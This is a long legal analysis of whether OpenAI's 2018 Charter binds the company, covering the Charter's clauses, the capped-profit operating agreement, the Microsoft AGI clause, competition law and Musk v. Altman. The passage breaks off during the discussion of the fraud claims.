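# Whether the OpenAI Charter of 2018 is legally enforceable

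## What the Charter promised in 2018, and what would make a promise binding

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, published its Charter, a short statement of principles, on its website on 9 April 2018. It promised, among other things, to use its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit, and to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI first. Lawyers, former employees and critics still disagree about whether anyone could sue OpenAI for breaking those promises.

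That disagreement involves three separate questions: whether a given promise has legal force, who has standing (the right to bring that particular claim to court), and what a judge could order if the claim succeeded. Answering one does not settle the others. A charity's directors may owe a legal duty that no member of the public can enforce, and the breach of a valid contract may entitle the injured side only to money.

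### Two documents called a charter

OpenAI was created in December 2015, when its incorporator filed a certificate of incorporation with the state of Delaware. The certificate, which also fixes the corporation's legal purpose, is attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's registry of charities. The stated purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and the resulting technology was to benefit the public. The certificate prohibits private gain and makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. The corporation has no shareholders. Under its bylaws, the directors are the only members and elect the board, so nobody outside the board has a vote.

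OpenAI published the Charter more than two years later as a web page. It has no signature, no named counterparty and no rule about how OpenAI may change it.

American lawyers also call a certificate of incorporation a "charter", so the OpenAI Charter is easily confused with OpenAI's certificate. On 10 April 2018 The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported a "new company charter", which sounds like a new founding document. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, uses "the charter" for the 2015 certificate and later for the 2018 web page. The promise to help a rival was not part of OpenAI's legal purpose in 2018, but a reader who misses the switch will suppose that it was. Three scholars of nonprofit law, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), took the organisation's charitable purposes from the certificate in *The Untold Nonprofit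 Story of OpenAI*.

In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation to make its purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes this wording in an open letter in which law professors, former OpenAI employees and others urged two state attorneys general to stop a planned restructuring. The new purpose repeats the Charter's mission sentence almost word for word. The mission has therefore had a legal basis since 2020, but that basis does not automatically extend to the Charter's detailed commitments. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI covers the mission in the certificate and the published Charter in separate paragraphs.

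### The text, clause by clause

The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It adds that OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. OpenAI (2025) cited the Charter for its definition of AGI in a letter to the California Attorney General. The Charter then sets out four groups of principles, which differ a good deal in whether a court could tell that OpenAI had broken one.

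Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". A judge could recognise an extreme breach, such as the sale of an AGI to officers planning a coup, but in less extreme cases, what counts as "unduly" is almost entirely a matter of opinion. The same passage contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and a more modest promise to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders. Courts would find the promise about conflicts of interest most familiar, because judges regularly decide who stood to gain from a decision and whether that person should have voted on it.

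The long-term safety section starts with a commitment to do the research "required to make AGI safe" and to promote its adoption across the field. A court could recognize a breach if OpenAI shut down all its safety work, but no court could determine how much research is "required". In the merge-and-assist clause that follows, OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This clause is the only part of the Charter structured like a contract term, with an event that triggers a duty, which is probably why critics single it out.

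The Charter's section on technical leadership promises very little. In it, OpenAI says it will strive to lead in areas that fit its mission and states its belief that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which is not a commitment it could breach. OpenAI could, however, quote the passage in its defence if anyone accused it of racing when it should have stood aside.

In the Charter's last section, on cooperation, OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and to provide "public goods". Its example was publishing most of its research, but it warned in the same sentence that safety and security concerns would probably reduce publishing later, so a plaintiff who complained of secrecy would have to rely on a passage that had predicted less publishing.

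### How a published promise can acquire legal force

A public promise can become legally binding in several ways, but a solemn tone does not make a web page enforceable.

| Route | What a claimant needs | The Charter taken alone, in April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Offer, acceptance, consideration (something given in exchange) and definite terms | OpenAI addressed the whole world and asked for nothing back |
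| Reliance | A clear promise, a reasonable decision to act on it, and a resulting loss | Possible for someone who changed course because of the Charter |
| Third-party beneficiary | A contract between other people who meant to benefit the claimant | The Charter is not itself a contract; OpenAI's investment contracts came later |
| Terms of a charitable gift | A donor who gave for a particular purpose, which the charity accepted | Gifts made before 9 April 2018 cannot have rested on its wording |
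| Directors' duties | A board acting against the nonprofit's legal purpose | The purpose is in the certificate; the Charter is at most evidence of its meaning |
| Agreement with a regulator | An undertaking that the regulator can enforce | The Charter is not one; California obtained an agreement in 2025 |
| Law against deceptive statements | A statement that misled people about something that mattered to them | A claimant would need to show, for example, that OpenAI never meant what it wrote |

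The last route usually ends in a penalty or an order to stop misleading people, and rarely in an order to keep the promise. The row on directors' duties matters more than it may seem, because the Charter could serve as evidence of what OpenAI's certificate of incorporation means. *Not for Private Gain* explains that courts in Delaware and California read a certificate much as they read a contract. Delaware judges look at outside evidence only if the wording is ambiguous, while Californian judges will look at it if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably bear. A judge might well want help interpreting "benefits all of humanity", and the Charter is OpenAI's own account of how it meant to pursue that goal.

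### A rival lab goes to court

A laboratory with a strong safety record might believe it is eighteen months from AGI and write to OpenAI, citing the merge-and-assist clause. If OpenAI declined and kept competing, the laboratory might ask a judge, relying only on the Charter, to order OpenAI to stop competing and start helping.

A laboratory seeking to enforce the Charter's promise of help would first face the problem that it never made a bargain with OpenAI. A reward poster can bind the person who put it up once somebody finds the lost dog, because the poster asks for the dog's return in exchange for the reward. The Charter did not ask anyone to become value-aligned in return for help, and the laboratory presumably pursued safety and AGI for its own reasons. It would have a better argument based on reliance if it could show, for instance, that it turned down a merger because it was counting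 on OpenAI, but it would still need a promise clear enough to rely on.

Any case for enforcing the Charter must rest on its wording. Courts generally ask whether the terms give them a basis for finding a breach and deciding on a remedy.

"Value-aligned" is too vague to enforce. The Charter has no list of values, no test of alignment and no arbiter, so each side's experts would describe the same laboratory in opposite ways. "Comes close" is a little better because the Charter defines AGI, but a judge would still need to know which kinds of work count and how to measure the remaining distance. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) dismisses worries that OpenAI might shift the goalposts, arguing that "no goalposts exist".

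The clause's only numerical threshold is an example, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI introduced it with the words "a typical triggering condition might be", so other cases will differ and even a typical case may not use this threshold. Someone would also have to estimate the probability, and the two companies would be unlikely to agree on who should do it.

The phrase "case-by-case agreements" is the biggest obstacle to enforcing the clause. OpenAI left the specifics to be worked out later, which makes the clause what contract lawyers call an agreement to agree. It did not specify whether help would mean staff, computing power, money, or the trained models, or who would own the result, and judges are reluctant to write missing terms themselves.

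Choosing a remedy would be no easier. A judge could order OpenAI to stop competing, but would first have to decide whether the order covered every product or only AGI research. An order to assist would force two companies to work together under the court's supervision, which courts very seldom do. To award damages, the court would have to put a price on help that nobody has described. The laboratory's most realistic request would be for an order requiring OpenAI only to negotiate in good faith. Some American courts enforce promises to negotiate, but typically between parties who made them to each other.

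### Would competition law allow the deal?

Suppose instead that both laboratories wanted the arrangement and settled every missing term. They would still be competitors agreeing not to compete.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead points out that if OpenAI merely stopped competing, it might be acting alone, with no agreement to prohibit. But assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, and the result could look like two competitors restricting output together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal statute that treats joint research more leniently, excludes agreements of that kind. In December 2024, the federal antitrust agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead does not conclude that the deal would be illegal. That would depend on its details,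 and laboratories can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance.

European law leads to a similar conclusion. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) analyses the clause under Article 101, the European Union's prohibition on anti-competitive agreements. The prohibition can apply to American companies and carries fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A truly unilateral public statement falls outside Article 101, but it may fall within it if other laboratories respond with matching statements. In a 2016 case on container shipping, the European Commission took the preliminary view that carriers had broken the rule by publicly announcing future price rises, without any direct agreement. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt the clause.

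Carrying out the clause also risks breaching competition law. Under the rules in force in 2021, joint research had a safe harbour if it did not limit output or eliminate effective competition in innovation. Where the new technology improved on an existing one, the partners' combined market share also had to be no more than 25%, which a leading AI developer might well exceed. Outside the safe harbour, the partners can still seek an exemption, but they have to prove the benefits of working together. Competition authorities generally assume that competition gives consumers better products, so the laboratories would need evidence to support OpenAI's concern that racing makes AGI less safe.

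Hua and Belfield find cooperation most problematic when it comes late, between firms that could each have finished alone, with no other viable competitor left. OpenAI's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is deliberately late. An authority could also quote OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, in which the company credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

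Hua and Belfield suggest ways OpenAI could honour the clause, if it wanted to, with less risk under competition law. It could slow its own work without consulting the leading laboratory, or move researchers to safety work instead of closing its AI development. These steps would not help the leading laboratory win a contract claim, because it would have to prove an agreement, and the clause is least likely to breach competition law when no agreement exists.

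### A fiduciary duty to humanity

A fiduciary must act loyally and carefully for someone else, as a trustee does for a child whose money she manages. Courts take such duties seriously. Latsonas cites *Meinhard v. Salmon*, in which Salmon, a New York businessman, took a valuable lease for himself without telling his partner, and Judge Cardozo held him to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". But Salmon's duty concerned one opportunity, and he owed it to one identifiable man who could sue. Humanity has conflicting interests and no one to represent it in court. Latsonas finds it hard to see how such a broad duty to humanity could constrain anyone.

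Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the people who guard OpenAI's mission as "agents without principals". Directors can aim for a profit target, and investors can measure whether they meet it. But the benefit of society is too open-ended for anyone to build reliable incentives around it.

On a narrower reading, the sentence was roughly true in 2018. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". On this reading, "our" loosely refers to the directors, and "humanity" to the people the purpose should benefit.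 The duty comes from Delaware law and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, so the directors would have owed it even if OpenAI had never published the Charter.

Typically, only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general have standing to sue to enforce its board's duties. A member of the public who believes that OpenAI has acted against humanity's interests can do little more than write to the attorney general.

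### How far the Charter bound OpenAI in 2018

The case for treating the Charter as binding is stronger than the hypothetical lawsuit suggests. OpenAI used the words "commit" or "committed" five times in about a page. Merge-and-assist would require a major sacrifice, and companies do not usually promise that without meaning it. Not for Private Gain quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2018 that "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable". People may well have joined or funded the laboratory because of what it had published. The promise also came from a charity, whose board could not lawfully put private profit ahead of its purpose.

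These points support the modest claim that the board could depart from the Charter only for a reason that served the charitable purpose, and that an attorney general could use the Charter as evidence of what OpenAI itself thought the purpose required. The open letter comes close to this view. Its signatories warned that a restructured OpenAI could easily abandon the Charter's commitments "without a mission-aligned reason", even after announcing that it would honour them. The Charter's defenders thus concede that an announcement alone does not bind a company.

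OpenAI's own description of the Charter as "the strategy we've refined over the past two years" weighs against even the modest claim, because a board may revise a strategy. Accountability to the public can also mean bad press rather than a lawsuit. A board that kept racing could cite the passage on technical leadership and argue that staying at the frontier was how it served humanity. Courts would probably give that judgment considerable deference if the directors had no personal stake in it.

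The Charter, published as a web page in April 2018, almost certainly gave neither rivals nor ordinary members of the public a right to enforce it. But 80,000 Hours staff wrote that it "remains binding", including its merge-and-assist commitment, in their introduction to *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer about the 2025 restructuring. If they are right, the Charter's force must come from a later agreement between OpenAI and someone else. From 2019, OpenAI was writing the Charter into agreements with its investors and employees.

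## The capped-profit operating agreement, 2019 to 2025

By early 2019, OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, but as a nonprofit it had no shares to sell. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

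OpenAI also wrote the Charter into the new company's legal documents. According to the announcement, the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims. All investors and employees signed agreements that put this obligation first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Unlike the 2018 web page, these contracts had identifiable parties, who had given money or work in exchange for what they received.

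### The structure, step by step

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner, and the investors and employees shared the profits as limited partners, without a role in running it. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

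The nonprofit then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit side, according to a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

By January 2023, OpenAI Global, LLC had replaced the partnership as the vehicle for outside investment. A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of partners, and its operating agreement sets out who runs the company and who gets paid. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the chain of companies as it stood in September 2025. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled OpenAI Global. A holding company owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The nonprofit, employees and investors had interests in the holding company.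 Investors could be entitled to most of the profits without having a say in who sat on the board.

### What the caps allowed

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Microsoft's caps, set out in the court order, were much lower.

| Date | Microsoft invested | Ceiling on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
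| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
| Together | $13 billion | $92 billion at first | about 7 |

The annual increase matters more than the starting multiple. If the increase compounds and first applied in January 2025, the cap on returns from Microsoft's $10 billion investment would pass $100 billion in January 2027 and reach 100 times the investment in 2040. So the longer OpenAI took to become very profitable, the less Microsoft would lose to the cap.

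The nonprofit would receive residual returns only after OpenAI LP reached its overall profit cap, which was "north of $250 billion" according to FindLaw's text of the order.

The open letter Not for Private Gain recalls that Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped profits. That was a fair description. A cap is a number, so a court could enforce it far more easily than anything in the Charter. The nonprofit was due the excess, so it had standing and a strong reason to sue. But a party owed money under a contract can agree to exchange it for something else. A charity must get a fair deal when it does so, and an attorney general can object if it does not, but nobody else has much say.

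### "In the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI used to display two passages of the operating agreement on its website. Neither appears on the current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* page.

In the first passage, OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This wording did not make the investors donors, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they were. A donor gives property away and can attach a purpose that the charity must respect. Microsoft, by contrast, paid $10 billion for a right to receive as much as $60 billion.

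The passage is a risk warning. An investor who lost everything and claimed that OpenAI had misled it about its prospects would have to explain why it signed a document that opened with this advice. OpenAI had taken this position from the start. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement saying investors were clear that "they should never expect a profit".

The warning gives the public nothing, because it helps defeat investors' claims however OpenAI spends their money. If an investor put in $10 million and sued over the loss, the warning would help OpenAI just as much if it had spent the money on a reckless race to AGI as if it had spent it on safety research.

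### The Charter takes precedence over profit

The second passage put the Charter into the contract. Not for Private Gain quotes it from the June 2023 version of OpenAI's structure page. Under it, the company's duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The agreement also stated that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest all its cash in research without owing the members anything.

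Together, these sentences rank the Charter above an obligation that did not exist under the same agreement. This makes sense as a defence against investors, though it is odd drafting for a promise to the public. In 2019, OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a "value-aligned organization" even if its investors received nothing. The precedence clause left it free to do so, and thus to keep the Charter's most expensive promise. An investor who sued over the lost profit would have a very poor case.

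It is much less clear whether the clause obliged OpenAI to keep that promise. The clause determines which takes priority when the Charter and profit conflict, but it adds no detail to the Charter's principles, so the merge-and-assist commitment lacked specific terms in the contract just as it had on the website. The clause also has little bearing on a board that keeps racing because it sincerely believes this serves the mission, since that reasoning does not depend on profit.

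OpenAI also had a tax reason for such wording. A charity can endanger its tax exemption if it runs a business for the private benefit of investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* links the structure to the nonprofit's exempt status, and quotes a requirement in the partnership agreement "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". OpenAI was still concerned about this in February 2022, when Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One objective was to take the nonprofit out of formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted a mission-first clause even if they never expected anyone to sue to enforce it.

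### Who could have sued on the clause

Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act allows an operating agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate the manager's fiduciary duties, but not to eliminate the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. A duty to put the Charter before profit was therefore valid. An operating agreement can also give rights to outsiders, but they get only the rights it sets out. OpenAI never published the full agreement, and the passages it did publish give outsiders no rights. The rival laboratory that wants OpenAI's help would be in much the same position as before.

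The remaining potential plaintiffs are the LLC's members, who can sue over a breach of the operating agreement and can sometimes sue on the company's behalf when its managers will not. But an investor that sued to enforce the Charter would pay legal fees and, if it won, reduce its own return.

Some employees had joined because of the Charter and might have cared about it more than their equity. But employees seem to have held their equity through the holding company, so they may not have been members of OpenAI Global. An employee would also have had to use the Charter's wording to show a judge what the company should have done differently.

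The nonprofit had the clearest right to invoke the clause but almost no need to, because it controlled the manager and could give it orders. If the nonprofit's own board was ignoring the Charter, the board was very unlikely to sue to enforce it.

In a follow-up letter of May 2025, Not for Private Gain argued that the duty was nevertheless enforceable. According to the letter, the operating agreement had changed the company's duties to match the nonprofit's, with the mission and Charter first, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce those duties through the nonprofit, because they had authority over its board and the nonprofit had full control of the company.

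This is a good argument, because without the clause the company's managers might have told an attorney general that their duties to investors prevented them from putting safety first. But the attorney general would be enforcing the nonprofit directors' duty to its charitable purpose, which they owed with or without the operating agreement. Only the nonprofit had both the power and a reason to invoke the clause, and an attorney general would have to prove that its failure to do so was a breach of duty rather than a judgment call.

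### November 2023

The clause came closest to being tested when investors considered suing OpenAI's board. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid". By Monday, most of the company's roughly 700 employees were threatening to leave, and investors were talking to lawyers.

*OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that the investors had received a share of future profits but "no actual control", and that it was unclear what a lawsuit would allege. Most of the venture capital firms had bought in during April 2023, through a $300 million offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion.

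*Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, by Tong, Hu and Godoy, cites law professors who doubted that such a suit would succeed. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut thought that nobody at OpenAI quite fitted the role of a wronged investor. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought that the LLC form might further insulate the nonprofit's directors, and that investors who did find a way to sue would have a "weak case". The article also relays a report that the nonprofit, whose board had fired the CEO, owned 2% of the operating company.

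The operating agreement would have further weakened the investors' case. Their natural complaint was that the directors had wrecked an extremely valuable company. The directors could have answered that the company had no obligation to make a profit, and that the investors had agreed to this in writing.

No court ruled on any of this, because Altman returned within days, and the professors were giving quick reactions to a contract that OpenAI had not published in full. But the episode suggests that the clause did more to protect directors than to give the public legal claims. Investors with large sums at stake struggled to find a claim, and a member of the public who thought that Altman's return betrayed the Charter would have had even weaker grounds to sue.

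Legal protection from lawsuits did not save the directors' jobs, because employees and Microsoft could put pressure on them without suing. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. Shareholders could do little, but employees and Microsoft held valuable stakes and supplied labour and computing power that OpenAI could not do without. After the directors fired Altman, Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, and most of those directors were soon gone.

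### Microsoft's AGI clause

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI contained another term that depended on an idea from the Charter. The news site The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that a 2019 clause allowed OpenAI to cut off Microsoft's access to its technology once OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached AGI. Unlike the precedence clause, this one had a definite consequence, and both companies had the money and strong reasons to argue over it.

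The clause probably did not always use the Charter's definition of AGI. In public, OpenAI defined the AGI it was keeping from investors as the Charter does, by how much human work a system can do. The contracts were private. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects what became known about them, including a December 2024 report on the 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

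That is a very different test. A system could do most human work and still fail it if competition had driven prices down, while a much less capable system might pass if it sold well enough. Microsoft's profit caps initially totaled $92 billion. If the report is right, OpenAI could not have cut off Microsoft's access until it was nearly able to pay Microsoft everything it owed.

The two companies then negotiated the clause away. Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the clause removed. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft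 would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to be the end of the clause, which seems right because neither the payments nor the licence to models and products now depends on AGI.

OpenAI had said that it was reserving AGI for the nonprofit and the rest of humanity. The public was not a party to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, however, so the two companies did not need the public's consent to change the terms.

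### What became of the agreement

The parties to the capped-profit arrangement also ended it by agreement, though two attorneys general reviewed the deal first. In the October 2025 recapitalization, investors and employees exchanged their capped profit shares for ordinary stock in OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps and also received stock. OpenAI puts the nonprofit's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at roughly 27%.

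OpenAI Global, LLC still exists. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a political disclosure form signed in California on 8 January 2026, lists it as a member of another OpenAI company. It presumably still has an operating agreement, which may still contain the precedence clause. But the outside investors now hold their shares in the PBC, so the remaining parties are probably other OpenAI companies, which are unlikely to sue each other over the Charter.

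Musk was never a party to the operating agreement. In March 2019 he asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit company. When he sued in 2024, he relied on his donations to the nonprofit, most of which he made before the capped-profit company existed.

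## Musk's lawsuit, 2024 to 2026: can a donor enforce OpenAI's promises?

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, co-chaired it with Altman and was one of its largest donors. His lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, gave American courts their best chance so far to decide whether OpenAI's early promises bind it. In January 2026 the judge ruled that a donor may sue, but in May a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### From a "founding agreement" to a charitable trust

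Musk first sued in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024, mainly for breach of contract. He said that he, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had made a "founding agreement" in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit, develop AGI for humanity's benefit, and share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. No signed document set all this out, so Musk pieced the agreement together from emails and the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before any judge had ruled on it.

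On 5 August 2024 Musk sued again, this time in federal court and with many more claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case in two and put the claims about OpenAI's promises first.

| Claim | What Musk relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Implied contract | An unwritten understanding with the other founders | Musk gave it up in October 2025 |
| Breach of charitable trust | Conditions he says he attached to his gifts | Too late (May 2026) |
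| Fraud and constructive fraud | Assurances in 2017 and early 2018 | Survived in January 2026, but did not go to the jury |
| Unjust enrichment | The same unwritten understanding | Too late (May 2026) |
| Microsoft: interference with contract | The implied contract | Dismissed in January 2026 |
| Microsoft: aiding a breach of duty | Microsoft's knowledge of OpenAI's alleged breach | Fell with the trust claim |

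None of these claims rested on the Charter, and Musk had good reason not to rely on it. He said he had given money on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. The Charter promises neither, since it does not mention nonprofit status and says OpenAI expects to publish less.

### What Musk gave, and when

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. According to FindLaw's text of the January 2026 order, he paid $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million for its office space between September 2016 and September 2020. He left the board on 20 February 2018, seven weeks before OpenAI published the Charter. After that he paid just under $10 million, all of it for the office.

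Roughly three-quarters of Musk's donations arrived before the Charter existed, and a charity cannot add terms to a gift years after accepting it. The Charter could at most be evidence of what both sides intended when the gifts were made.

The later rent payments are a little different because Musk made most of them after the Charter was published. But he had already agreed, on the day he resigned, to "continue to donate and advise". He would have had to show that he kept paying because of the Charter, and that OpenAI accepted the money on that understanding. Emails disclosed in the case show that Musk replied "Sounds fine" when Altman sent him a draft about a week before publication, which suggests a more casual attitude to the Charter.

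### The injunction

In November 2024 Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to halt OpenAI's planned conversion while the case went on. Such an order normally requires the plaintiff to show that he is likely to win. In March 2025 she refused, calling the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up". She offered an early trial instead, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Law360 that he intended to accept (*Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

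Some lawyers thought Musk's chances were worse than even. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. She compared Musk to a parent who has no say in whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. She is right about most gifts, but trust law gives donors another basis for a claim, because someone who gives property for a specific charitable purpose can create a trust without making a contract.

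### Can a donor sue a charity?

Traditionally, a donor cannot enforce a charity's promises, because the donor has parted with the money and the attorney general polices the charity for the public. OpenAI (2025) relied on this tradition in its motion for summary judgment, a request to end the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had not made the donations himself, that he could not rely on newer rules favouring donors, and that he would lack standing even if he had given directly. Gonzalez Rogers rejected all three arguments on 15 January 2026.

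She began with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 decision of the California Supreme Court. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. *Holt* extended the right to anyone with a "sufficient special interest", such as a trustee, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. The court's concern about "harassing litigation" against charities was about suits by the general public. Justice Traynor added that donors who direct their gifts to particular purposes also have an interest, though the decision did not depend on that remark.

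*L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005) was closer to Musk's situation. A donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA, with the money to go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the gift's conditions. UCLA never appointed anyone qualified, and the donor sued. The court rejected UCLA's argument that only the attorney general could sue.

The judge's third authority was the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow. Under the second edition, from 1959, the person who created a charitable trust (the settlor) could not sue to enforce it. Section 94 of the third edition, published in 2012, lists the settlor among those who can. OpenAI objected that California had never adopted this change. Gonzalez Rogers replied that *Holt* had brought the second edition into California law, and that the state's courts now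 treat the third as its update and do not adopt it phrase by phrase.

OpenAI also argued that a California statute on charity lawsuits could not apply to a Delaware corporation. The judge disagreed, because OpenAI has its main office in California and built up its charitable assets there.

Her reasoning is sound, but less secure than she made it seem. The donor in *L.B.* set express conditions and named an alternative recipient if UCLA broke them, while Musk's gifts had no comparable terms. Several of the other California cases she cited show only that courts consult the third edition, not that any donor can sue. Her argument is also circular in one respect, because Musk is a settlor only if his gifts created a trust, and she left that question for trial.

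### Gifts through intermediaries

All of Musk's cash donations to OpenAI went through intermediaries. While OpenAI waited for its tax exemption, he gave to YC.org, its fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that receives donations for a new one). Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately but gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to recommend where it goes, which the fund does not have to follow.

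OpenAI argued that Musk's use of intermediaries broke any legal link between him and the money. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a donor's suit over his fund's fees. Gonzalez Rogers thought the comparison poor. Pinkert was suing his own fund over fees on which he had reserved no right to advise, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received his gift over what it did with the money, and he had used his right to advise by sending the money there. Nobody could point to an occasion when an intermediary had failed to pass the money on. If using an intermediary took away a donor's right to sue, she wrote, a great many charitable trusts would go largely unenforced.

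### A specific purpose, or just a gift

OpenAI's best argument was that Musk had made a general gift, consistent with its "charter and mission". (This lower-case "charter" probably means the certificate of incorporation, since much of the money came before the Charter was published in April 2018.) Under the third Restatement, a gift to a charity for a specific purpose, such as medical research, creates a trust, but a gift for its "general purposes" does not. The charity must still use a general gift charitably, but the donor has no special terms to enforce.

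Gonzalez Rogers answered that a purpose can be specific and still match what the charity already does. A donation "to support medical research" creates a trust even when it goes to a research hospital. Likewise, Musk could have given on condition that a nonprofit, open-source laboratory remain one. Whether he did was a disputed question of fact.

To enforce a trust, a donor needs some evidence from around the time of the gift that the donor set a condition and the charity accepted it. Supporting the charity's mission and hoping it will keep to it is not enough. Almost every donor does that, so nearly all of them would have a trust to enforce, and the distinction in the Restatement would disappear.

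Musk's evidence that his donations were conditional was suggestive but thin. In 2015 Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk wrote back, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical", and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer presented this exchange as proof of a condition. The exchange reads more naturally as a donor asking questions before committing. The defence argued that the donations were not specific enough to create a trust, or, as The Decoder (2026) puts it, that they came with no strings attached.

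The open-source condition was the weaker of the two. OpenAI's certificate committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In a January 2016 email, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI published the email after Musk sued.

A donor relying on the Charter would face the same test. If someone had given OpenAI $5 million in 2019 with a letter restricting the money to work that followed the Charter, and OpenAI had accepted those terms, that donor could probably have sued under Gonzalez Rogers's reading of the law. Someone who gave because they liked the Charter, without restricting the gift, would have had a much weaker case.

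### "Then it was a lie"

The fraud claims had better evidence. In September 2017, during an argument over how to raise more money, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent similar assurances through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director who also worked for Musk.

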